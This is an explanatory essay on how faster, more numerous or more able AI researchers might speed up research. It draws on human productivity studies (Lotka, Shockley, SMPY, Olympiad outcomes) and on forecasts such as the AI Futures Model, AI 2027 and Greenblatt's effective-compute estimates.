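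Working faster helps more than adding workers when each step depends on the one before, as in a proof. Suppose a project consists of 64 pieces of work, each of which takes a person one month. The table shows how long the project takes if no time is lost to coordination or waiting.

| How the pieces depend on each other | 16 people | One researcher, 16 times as fast | 64 people | One researcher, 64 times as fast |
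|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Eight stages of eight pieces each | 8 months | 4 months | 8 months | 1 month |
| One chain of 64 | 64 months | 4 months | 64 months | 1 month |

In the middle row, 56 of the 64 people have nothing to do at any given moment. The group has an advantage only if its members know different things or the work needs many people at once.

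For this reason, Forethought's model of AI software research applies the exponent of 0.6 to the number of copies but not to their speed. It then takes the square root of the total labour, because the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined gain of about 15 times. With the same exponents, 16 times as many researchers would make progress 2.3 times as fast, and thinking 16 times as fast would make it 4 times as fast. For 64, the figures are 3.5 and 8. Forethought also considered other evidence and settled on a central estimate of 8 for the combined gain from 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32.

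For the cancer laboratory, the choice between speed and number matters less, because half of the eight years is spent waiting. If λ is 0.5, 16 times as many researchers finish the thinking in one year instead of four, and the drug arrives after five years. With systems that think 16 times as fast, it arrives after four and a quarter years. In a project that is 99% thinking, having 16 times as many researchers makes the whole project 3.9 times as fast, while thinking 16 times as fast makes it 13.9 times as fast.

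### The slow-company thought experiment

Nobody has run an AI company with researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who both write about the future of AI, suggest imagining the opposite. They compare three companies that are trying to improve AI algorithms, measuring each company's computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

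| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading company that has hired quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

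SlowCorp has about 15 staff-years of labour, NormalCorp has 4,000 and AutomatedCorp has 10 million, but all three have the same total computing power. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to get very little done in its week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. If losing that much time and labour slows progress at least tenfold, they argue, then gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be slowed drastically but AutomatedCorp would speed up only a little has to explain why the two cases differ.

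Because each extra worker adds less than the last, the comparison makes SlowCorp's workforce only five times smaller than NormalCorp's, but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. This is like assuming a parallel exponent of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger one, so that each is worth a factor of about three. The comparison also assumes that the AI researchers are as varied in their thinking as people.

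The cases might differ partly because companies have already balanced their staff against their computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but 100 times as much water hardly improves it. They doubt this balance matters much in AI research, because researchers kept making progress while their computing power grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. They also ask us to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. To the aliens, an ordinary human company would look much like AutomatedCorp, and they might wrongly conclude that such speed would be wasted.

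A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that SlowCorp would not know how to use its 625,000 chips per researcher, because today's methods were developed in companies with far fewer chips per researcher. A SlowCorp that had always worked under these conditions would have found better methods, such as training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. This weakens the argument considerably, since some of SlowCorp's imagined failure comes from the sudden change in conditions rather than from the lack of labour.

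Another commenter thought that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and considered a tenfold gain more likely than a twentyfold one. Someone replied that even with an exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would be worth about as much as a fivefold increase in speed, and that the AI researchers would also think 50 times as fast. The person replying called 0.4 about the harshest penalty they had heard of, although Sequeira and Neves found a harsher average of 0.2.

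AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp, because it has 50 times as many researchers and they think 50 times as fast. If progress rises as a single power of labour, a 20-fold gain in progress implies an exponent of about 0.38. Four copies thinking at four times human speed would then make progress 2.9 times as fast, and eight copies at eight times human speed would make it 4.9 times as fast. With the commenter's tenfold gain, the figures are 2.3 and 3.4. All four figures are probably a little too high for speed and number alone, because AutomatedCorp's researchers are also better than NormalCorp's.

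## How much more the ablest human researchers produce

Instead of faster or more numerous researchers, the cancer laboratory might want better ones. The only direct evidence on what extra ability adds to research comes from differences between people, and their output differs enormously. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of several thousand chemists and physicists and found that, roughly,

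authors with n papers = authors with one paper / n²

Under Lotka's law, one author publishes 16 papers for every 256 who publish only one, and one publishes 64 for every 4,096 who publish only one. About 61% of authors have a single paper.

Lotka left out people who had published nothing. In the 1950s, the physicist William Shockley studied all the professional staff of large laboratories in government, industry and universities. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical result, in which more than a third of the staff published no papers over four years and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the total.

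### Shockley's eight factors

Shockley's explanation, published in 1957, was that modest advantages multiply. He suggested that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, lists eight of them: thinking of a good problem, being able to work on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, making use of criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, then

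rate of publishing ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

A chemist who is 1.4 times as likely as a typical colleague to clear each of the eight hurdles will publish about 15 times as many papers (1.4⁸), though her colleagues wouldn't consider her 15 times as able. The table shows how quickly such advantages multiply.

| Advantage on each factor | Output if it applies to all eight | Output if it applies to only four |
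|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.2 times | 4.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.41 times | 16 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 times | 26 times | 5.1 times |
| 1.68 times | 64 times | 8 times |

How rare such people are depends on whether the eight skills go together. Suppose about one researcher in six is at least 1.4 times as good as is typical at any given hurdle. If the skills always go together, one in six will be that good at all eight, and so will publish about 15 times as much as is typical. If the skills are unrelated, only about one in 2.5 million will be that good at all eight. But a researcher can also publish 15 times as much by being much better at a few hurdles and ordinary at the rest, so about one in 430 will do so if each skill is spread in the same way as the total.

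Multiplying many unrelated factors produces a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Most people then have low output and a few have very high output, as Shockley found.

A single weak factor can cancel out strengths in all the others. Someone who is 1.4 times as good at seven hurdles but only a tenth as likely to clear the eighth publishes about as much as a typical colleague. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that a collaborator can make up for such a weakness, so a researcher with one great strength may do much better in a team than alone.

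Better skills can also add only so much in this model, because the chance of clearing a hurdle can't exceed 100%. If a typical researcher has an 80% chance of clearing each hurdle, about 17% of attempts end in a paper, and somebody who never failed would publish only six times as much from the same number of attempts. If the typical chance is 60%, somebody who never failed would publish 60 times as much.

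Shockley counted papers but did not measure the eight factors. His model explains how small differences in skill could produce the skew, but other explanations fit the same counts.

### Precocious children

To find out how much ability contributes to a scientist's output, we need to measure it before the career begins. Otherwise we are inferring ability from the output we want to explain. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the best-known attempt, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, in 1971. Lubinski and Benbow, who later ran it, describe five groups with more than 5,000 members in total in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006).

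Most members of the three oldest groups had scored in the top 3% on a school test, and took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at age 12 or 13. The SAT is meant for pupils four or five years older, so able and exceptionally able children get very different scores on it, whereas both get nearly everything right on a test for their own age. Stanley and his successors followed the people in all three groups for decades.

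Lubinski, Benbow and a colleague studied children who were all in the top 1% in mathematics. They compared the top quarter of this group, whose maths scores averaged 620, with the bottom quarter, whose scores averaged 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter were more likely to have a doctorate, a patent, a high income or a permanent post at a leading university.

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) similarly compares more than 2,300 participants by their combined maths and verbal scores. At a follow-up more than 25 years later, 13.2% of the top quarter had a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter and about 1% of American adults. So the top quarter was 2.75 times as likely as the bottom to have one. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence* gives 3.01, but that appears to be the odds ratio. For scholarly and literary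 publications, the page gives ratios of 4.55 to 4.97.

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tests whether the high scorers did better only because they got into better degree courses. It uses 1,586 participants from the same project, grouped by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within each group, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

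Lubinski and Benbow think the evidence refutes the ability threshold, a level beyond which many psychologists had believed more ability makes no difference. But they compared whether people had at least one patent or publication, not how many they had. If inventors in the top quarter also had more patents each, the gap in output would be larger than 2.75.

Even among the most able, many people produced no research. Lubinski and Benbow give results for 320 people from their own study and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University, all of whom had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in maths or verbal reasoning by age 13. In the first group, 15% had a patent and 24% had a peer-reviewed publication. In the Duke group, 9% had a patent and 39% had a publication. Many of the others had gone into law, medicine or business. One person in the Duke group held 43 patents. Everyone in both groups had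 exceptional scores, so most of the difference in output must come from something else.

Choosing a career in a field where people patent things may matter as much as an extreme test score. The project also followed science students at leading American graduate schools, and ten years later 26.6% of them had patents, compared with 19.0% of people whose maths scores in childhood were in the top 1 in 10,000.

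The kind of ability matters too, and a single figure for ability hides it. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* separates the level of ability, which predicts how much people achieve, from the pattern of strengths, which predicts the field they achieve it in. Of 563 participants who also took tests of spatial reasoning, 160 had a patent or publication by the age of 48. Their maths, verbal and spatial scores at 13 together accounted for 18% of the variation in which of four creative fields they had contributed to.

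### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000 and looked up their later doctorates, publications, citations and prizes in mathematics. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Agarwal and Gaule compared participants from the same country and year.

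| Later outcome | Change with each extra point | Change with 11 extra points (one SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 1 percentage point | 11 percentage points |
| Publications | 2.6% | about 33% |
| Citations | 4.3% | about 60% |
| Invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 0.1 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.03 percentage points | 0.33 percentage points |

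If the same percentages apply across the whole scale, a perfect score corresponds to about three times as many publications and six times as many citations as a score of zero. These are large effects for a test taken at school, but they are much smaller than the differences Lotka and Shockley found between researchers.

The percentages for publications and citations are approximate because Agarwal and Gaule added one to everyone's count before taking logarithms, as many participants had published nothing. Only about 22% of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, so part of the effect is that high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. But exam scores also depend partly on luck, which usually makes the effect of ability look smaller than it is.

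The gap is widest for the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win it as people with doctorates from the ten best departments. The comparison rests on very few people, since only about nine of the 4,710 participants won the prize.

A prize can also turn a moderate difference into a huge ratio. Suppose that mathematical achievement follows a bell curve in two groups, and a prize goes to everyone more than three SDs above the first group's average. If the second group's average is one SD higher, its members are 17 times as likely to win, and if it is 1.5 SDs higher, 50 times as likely. So the 50-fold ratio is compatible with a gap that most people would call large but not astonishing.

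### Accumulated advantage and resources

A good score may also help a career directly. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that it could raise a pupil's confidence or open the way to a better university, and so lead to later success even if the test measured nothing useful. The precocious-youth project also offered its participants fast-paced courses and other help, which may have contributed to their later achievements.

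The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of accumulation the Matthew effect, after the line in Matthew's Gospel that those who have will receive more. Well-known scientists more easily get grants, students and attention, and use them to become better known. Some readers of the blog post about Shockley preferred this explanation to his.

A simple model shows that cumulative advantage, where past success makes further success more likely, can produce enormous gaps in output between equally able researchers. Two researchers start with one published paper each. Every further paper goes to one of them at random, but a researcher with twice as many papers as the other is twice as likely to get the next one. In the long run, every division of the papers between them is equally likely. In about 12% of such pairs, one researcher ends up with at least 16 times as many papers as the other, and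 in about 3%, at least 64 times as many.

The effect exists in real careers, though they are less arbitrary than that. In 2018 Thijs Bol and colleagues compared young Dutch scientists who had narrowly won an early grant with others who had narrowly missed it. Reviewers had given the two groups almost the same scores, yet over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research money.

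Resources also distort comparisons of output. If a professor's name appears on 48 papers a year and a researcher working alone writes three, the ratio is 16. But if the professor has 15 assistants, the group produces three papers per person, and the professor may be no better than the lone researcher. A quality multiple compares people with the same time and resources, which paper counts rarely do.

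Agarwal and Gaule's data show that circumstances matter a lot even for people with the same measured ability. Participants from low-income countries produced 29% fewer publications and received 43% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same Olympiad score. (The paper gives these figures as 34% and 56% because it treats differences in logarithms as percentages.) They were also about half as likely to get a doctorate from a top department.

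Agarwal and Gaule can't say why. Universities in poorer countries may be worse, or talented people there may need better-paid work. Pupils in those countries may also train harder for the contest, in which case the same score would mean less ability.

### Sinatra's model of skill and luck

In 2016 the network scientist Roberta Sinatra and colleagues proposed a way to separate a scientist's ability from luck. They had studied the careers of 2,887 physicists and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any of those in between. Scientists publish their best work early mainly because they publish more papers when they are young.

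If people steadily improved with experience, their best papers would tend to come late. Sinatra and colleagues instead assumed that

impact of a paper = Q × p

Impact is the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years. Each scientist has a Q that stays the same throughout their career. The other factor, p, is the luck of the project, which everyone draws from the same distribution. A scientist with twice the Q gets twice as many citations from an equally lucky project. Someone who publishes more papers gets more draws of p, and so has a better chance of a great success.

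Suppose a Q one SD above the typical level multiplies citations by 1.6, while luck one SD above the typical level multiplies them by 2.5. Q then accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the logarithm of citations. If one physicist has twice the Q of another and each writes one paper, the weaker physicist's paper will get more citations about 30% of the time. If they have the same Q, one of the two papers will get at least 16 times as many citations as the other about 3% of the time.

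We can therefore learn little about a scientist from a single famous paper but much more from a long career, because luck averages out over many papers while Q stays the same. Q's stability is good evidence that some scientists' work has more impact for lasting reasons.

Sinatra and colleagues calculated Q from citations, so it includes both ability and anything else that raises citations throughout a career, such as a famous university, strong co-authors or a popular subject. A scientist who had built up an advantage before their first paper could have a high Q for that reason alone. Lu Liu and colleagues later found that a scientist's best papers tend to come close together, in "hot streaks", which wouldn't happen if Q were constant and the luck of each paper were independent.

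### Newton and Ortega

Even if a few scientists write most of the important papers, science might still depend on everyone else. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis. The opposite view, the Newton hypothesis, is that progress depends on a small number of outstanding scientists, who build mainly on each other's work. It is named after Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

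This matters to the cancer laboratory's board because, if Newton's followers are right, a few excellent AI systems could be worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

Citation studies mostly support the Newton hypothesis. In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole found that most of the citations in physics went to a small minority of physicists. They suggested that science could advance as fast with fewer scientists. In 2010 Lutz Bornmann and colleagues found that highly cited papers in the life, health, physical and social sciences relied more on other highly cited papers than less cited papers did. If extra researchers contribute as little as the Coles thought, that would help explain the low parallel exponents that economists find.

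Citations are a poor record of who did the necessary work. A paper announcing a new cancer drug will cite the biologist who discovered the drug's target. It may not cite the people who ruled out 30 other targets, bred the mice or checked that the instruments worked. Authors also tend to cite researchers who are already famous (the Matthew effect), which makes elite researchers look more essential than they are.

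The sudden deaths of outstanding scientists provide a better test. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. In a later study of a larger group, Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders then published more in the dead scientists' fields, and that their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. So the collaborators' loss was lasting, but the field as a whole partly made up for it. Some of the eminent scientists may even have kept outsiders out of their fields.

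Simultaneous discovery is the main evidence that no individual is essential. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. According to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, individual inventors in Britain and Germany developed the jet engine at practically the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. If somebody else would have made a discovery a year later, the discoverer sped up progress by a year, however brilliant the work was.

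These lists don't show how often this happens. They leave out discoveries that only one person made and those that nobody made for decades after they became possible, such as gene editing with CRISPR in Amodei's example. Rivals may also depend on the same earlier breakthrough, which could have come from one exceptional person.

Merton thought the two views could both be true. He counted 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that about 30 other scientists had also made. None of these discoveries had needed Kelvin, but it took many people, some of them outstanding, to match what he did alone. This is close to counting how many researchers Kelvin equaled, though he didn't equal 30 of these scientists, because they also made other discoveries.

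How much a field would lose without its best researcher depends on how many others are working on the same problem. Suppose an ordinary researcher would need 100 years on average to make a certain discovery, and an outstanding one is 16 times as likely to make it in any given year. With 100 ordinary researchers, the average wait is a year, and adding the outstanding one shortens it to about ten months. With only four ordinary researchers, the wait falls from 25 years to five. The outstanding researcher is equally good in both fields but saves two months in one and 20 years in the other. (The example assumes that everyone works independently.)

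### From output back to ability

Extra ability shows no sign of ceasing to help within the human range. In Agarwal and Gaule's data, people with higher Olympiad scores achieve more later, across the range of scores, and points on the hardest problems best predict later achievement. Lubinski and Benbow go further, claiming that more ability is always better, other things being equal.

It is harder to tell whether each step adds as much as the last. The share of people with a patent rises from 4.8% in the bottom quarter of the top 1% to 13.2% in the top quarter, and to 19.0% among those in the top 1 in 10,000 for maths. The second rise is proportionally smaller, which might mean that the gains from extra ability are starting to shrink. But these groups overlap, and they were selected on different scores and followed up at different ages. None of the studies measures research taste separately,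 so forecasters rely on surveys of AI researchers for that.

The gaps in output don't translate directly into gaps in ability. Suppose the laboratory wants to hire a chemist who produced 16 times as many useful results as a typical colleague over the past five years. Shockley would have approved, because he thought managers should hire the best researchers even if they cost more. He noticed that these researchers might be paid only 50% to 100% more than average while producing at least ten times as much.

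However, part of the chemist's record was probably luck. If output follows a log-normal distribution and half of the variation in its logarithm persists from one period to the next, the best guess for the chemist's output over the next five years is √16, or four, times a typical colleague's. For somebody whose past output was 64 times a typical colleague's, the best guess is eight times.

Some of the lasting advantage comes from equipment, assistants and reputation rather than ability. If ability accounts for half of the lasting advantage, it multiplies the first chemist's output by 2 and the second's by 2.8. These shares are guesses, and the factors would be larger in a field where luck matters less. But in Shockley's model, a researcher could double their output by being only 9% better at each of the eight hurdles.

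## Estimates of ability beyond the best human

The careers of human researchers can't show what a researcher better than all of them would achieve. Forecasters therefore extrapolate from the gap between ordinary and outstanding researchers, assuming that each further step of the same size multiplies productivity by the same factor. Suppose the cancer laboratory's best chemist is three SDs above its median chemist and learns four times as much from each experiment. On this assumption, an AI three SDs better than the best chemist would learn 16 times as much per experiment as the median chemist, and an AI six SDs better than the best chemist would learn 64 times as much.

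### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI systems might gradually take over research into AI software. It measures research taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median researcher at a leading AI company has a taste of 1, and every SD above the median multiplies taste by the same factor, f, so that

taste = f^s

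where s is the number of SDs above the median. In the 2025 version, the best researcher in a thousand, who is about 3.1 SDs above the median, had a taste of 3.7. A discussion of the model rounded the distance to three SDs, which makes f about 1.55.

In new estimates published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland put the best researcher's taste at 4, and a colleague puts it at 4.35. The table shows how far above the median an AI would have to be under each assumption.

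| Assumption | Factor per SD (f) | SDs for a taste of 16 | SDs for a taste of 64 | Taste at nine SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times per SD | 1.50 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 38 |
| 3.7 times over three SDs | 1.55 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 51 |
| 4 times over 3.1 SDs | 1.56 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 56 |
| 4.35 times over 3.1 SDs | 1.61 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 71 |

Small differences in f have large effects far from the median. Raising f from 1.50 to 1.61 nearly doubles the taste of an AI nine SDs above the median.

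If the best researcher has a taste of 4, a taste of 16 is as many standard deviations (SDs) above the best researcher as the best is above the median. A taste of 64, the level of the model's "superintelligent AI researcher", is twice as far above the best. To give SDs a meaning beyond the human range, the AI Futures Project imagines drawing more and more researchers from parallel Earths. On a bell curve, about one in 3.5 billion of them would have a taste of 16, and one in 140 billion billion would have a taste of 64.

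The model assumes that each doubling of effective compute moves an AI up by a fixed number of SDs. The AI replaces every researcher it outperforms, and the company's taste is the average over the remaining researchers and the AI's copies. If f is 1.56, a company of humans has an average taste of about 1.1. An AI equal to the median researcher replaces the weaker half and raises the average to about 1.24. An AI equal to the best researcher raises it to 4, and after that the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's.

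One reader objected to the averaging because the best researchers also choose directions for everyone else. One of the modellers replied that they had meant to change it but didn't get to it in time. If the best researchers' choices already give the whole company a taste of 4, an AI with a taste of 16 would make the company's taste only four times as good, compared with more than 14 times under the averaging rule.

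The model multiplies taste by the amount of experimentation to get research effort, so better taste can avoid the limit that Amdahl's law puts on faster thinking. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine an AI that is superb at selecting experiments but can't help carry them out, and carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. If the AI only saved researchers the other half, it could at most double the rate of progress. But if it selects experiments that are 16 times as valuable, progress is 16 times as fast, even though no experiment finishes sooner. This works only if such experiments exist and the company has the resources to run them.

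### Where the estimates of taste come from

*Takeoff Forecast* is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. For it, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first version would make progress 6.25 times as fast, or 3.25 times as fast counting only the difference in research taste. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the overall difference.

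These are opinions about imaginary companies, from a handful of people the forecasters knew. They also concern AI research, so the best chemist in the cancer laboratory may not have a similar lead.

The modellers also used a survey with 12 responses to check whether f is constant within the human range. They compared the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the best researcher with the gain per SD between the median and the best. If extra ability mattered less near the top, the first figure would be clearly smaller. The typical ratio was 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. The answers therefore showed little sign of flattening, but the modeller who reported the result advised treating it very sceptically.

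The factor of 1.5 in the table comes from a discussion of Forethought's model of AI software research, where one of the model's authors used it as an example of how to value ability. No number of ordinary people might be enough to match a genius, so we instead ask how many average researchers would match one who is slightly better than average. Suppose three would match a researcher who is one SD better, and that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. One SD is then worth a factor of 1.5, and we can repeat the step as often as we like.

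By this method, a mind that makes progress 16 times as fast counts as about 1,800 average researchers, and one 64 times as fast counts as about 78,000. Forethought's author admits that adding real people wouldn't keep helping at that rate, but the extra "researchers" mostly stand for greater ability, which might. The method makes two unrealistic assumptions, that ability can be converted into people and that extra people help without limit, and the author hopes they roughly cancel out.

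### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland originally gave each level of AI a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means one week of research with the AI improves algorithms as much as five weeks without it.

| Level of AI | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder, 30 times as fast, with 30 agents per human researcher | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human at all AI research, with the same speed and numbers | 25 |
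| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the best researcher's lead over the median | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Have a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

For the first level, they guessed how much cheap coding would help in several ways, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs and giving all the computing power to the most urgent project. Multiplying the guesses gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

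Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for the second level. The first multiplied many separate benefits and gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The second started with a factor of 7 for 30 times the speed, then multiplied by 3 for 30 times the number and by 2.5 for bringing everyone up to the level of the best. They guessed that the copies' lack of variety would roughly halve the result, leaving 26. The third used the interviews with five AI researchers about 30 copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20, with an average of about 5. They doubled this because the question covered all AI progress, about half of which comes from more computing power, and again multiplied by 2.5, which gave 24.

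They found the agreement between 26 and 24 surprising and settled on 25. But both methods use the factor of 2.5 from the survey of eight friends, so the methods are less independent than they look.

The multipliers include ability beyond the best human only from the third level. If going from the median to the best human multiplies progress by 3.25, two more steps of the same size multiply it by 3.25², or about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. With the newer estimate of 4 for each step, the factor would be 16 and the multiplier 400. For the last level, the same reasoning gave a further factor of about 18, which was reduced to 8 because returns were expected to diminish. So a factor of 80 in the final multiplier of 2,000 comes from exceeding the best human, and the remaining factor of 25 comes from matching the best human with faster and more numerous copies.

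Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a multiplier of 1,000,000 for the AIs of 2035. They describe it as a kind of average over fields where the multiplier might be 1,000 and fields where it is infinite because humans would never have made the discoveries.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Model replaced the fixed multipliers with a gain calculated at each moment from the AI's taste, its coding ability and the available computing power. The AI Futures Project also estimated how quickly AIs acquire taste, based on how fast they had moved through the human range on other measures. This rate was slower than *AI 2027* had implied, which is the main reason very rapid acceleration is less likely in the new model. In the August 2026 update, Lifland raised his estimate of the rate by about a tenth.

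### What ten times the effective compute would buy

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the slow-company thought experiment, estimates how much an AI's ability would rise with better algorithms. A company can use better algorithms to run more copies, run each copy faster or make each copy more able. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold rise in effective compute would allow three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a gain in ability that he describes in two ways.

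The first description is rank within a profession. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold gain, and Greenblatt suggests a 20-fold gain for each tenfold rise in effective compute. For an AI that is already the best, a further tenfold gain is like being the best engineer on ten Earths instead of one. Greenblatt prefers the second description, a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations.

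He then imagines an AI company that has fully automated its research and gains six tenfold rises, a millionfold increase in all.

| | At the start | After six tenfold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed | 50 times human | 200 times human |
| Ability at AI research, by rank | 10th best human | Best of 10 million Earths |
| Ability at AI research, by SDs | 0.5 SDs below the best human | 6.7 SDs above the best human |

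Greenblatt gets the initial speed of 50 by multiplying four guesses: 3 for working all hours, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination and 2 for using cheaper, faster models for some of the work. The product is 60, which he rounds down. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the work of a million researchers at the start and four billion at the end. He reaches four billion by rounding up along the way, and exact multiplication gives about 2.8 billion.

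The figure of 1.2 SDs is based partly on exam results. GPT-4 scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE (an exam for graduate schools), 1.2 on the LSAT (an exam for law schools) and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The average gain is 1.2. But Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the gain per tenfold increase could be as low as 0.8.

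OpenAI's reasoning models give similar results. On competitive programming and a school mathematics contest, o1 was about one SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 is plausible.

Evidence from the game of Go suggests faster gains. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat better than the best. That is a gain of 1.9 SDs from less than three times the computing, or about 4 SDs per tenfold increase. However, comparing two moments in one training run can make progress look too fast, and Go programs in general took longer to pass through the human range. Greenblatt thinks the figure might be closer to one SD if the program couldn't search through possible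 moves while playing.

He also gives a little weight to evidence from human brains. People whose brains are 12% larger, which is one SD, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A brain with ten times the volume would be about 20 SDs larger, which implies an IQ 6 SDs higher, although other ways of matching brains to computers give as little as 3. His overall estimate is "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

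If each tenfold rise in effective compute adds 1.2 SDs of ability, and each SD multiplies research taste by the AI Futures Project's factor of 1.56, then going from the best researcher's taste of 4 to a taste of 16 takes 3.1 SDs, or about 380 times as much effective compute. Going from 4 to 64 takes 6.2 SDs, or about 150,000 times as much. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as Greenblatt estimates for the recent past, these increases would take 2.2 and 4.4 years. But if AI research were like Go and each tenfold rise added 4 SDs, reaching 16 and 64 would take only 6 and 35 times as much effective compute.

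A related calculation from Forethought gave inconsistent answers. The model's parameters implied that a tenfold rise in effective compute makes researchers' progress 4 times as fast, but combining Greenblatt's estimates with the survey of eight friends gave only 2.2 times. At the first rate, progress 16 times as fast would need 100 times as much effective compute, and progress 64 times as fast would need 1,000 times as much. At the second rate, they would need about 3,300 and 190,000 times as much. Forethought took the difference as a sign that the model might give too much weight to ability. Part of the difference arises because Greenblatt uses some of each tenfold rise for copies and speed.

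### Why rank and standard deviations disagree

Greenblatt's two descriptions of ability roughly agree near the top of the human range but give very different results above it. In a profession of two million people, someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th. At two SDs the rank is about 50,000th, at three 2,700th and at four 63rd. Moving from the median to one SD improves rank about threefold, while moving from three SDs to four improves it more than 40-fold. Because each additional SD improves rank by a larger factor, a 20-fold gain in rank corresponds to fewer SDs as the AI improves.

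If k is the number of tenfold rises in effective compute, the share of people who would still be better than the AI shrinks roughly as follows:

rank model: 10^(−a × k)

SD model: 10^(−b × k²)

where a and b are constants. The squared term makes the second share shrink much faster once k is large.

The best person on 500 Earths would be six SDs above the median of the profession, and the best on 400,000 Earths would be seven. In the rank model, a millionfold increase makes the AI as good at AI research as the best person on ten million Earths, which is only about 7.4 SDs above the median. In the SD model, the same increase takes it to 11.7 SDs. If the best human has a taste of 4 and each further SD multiplies taste by 1.56, the AI's taste is about 12 in the rank model, which is short of 16, and about 80 in the SD model, which is well past 64.

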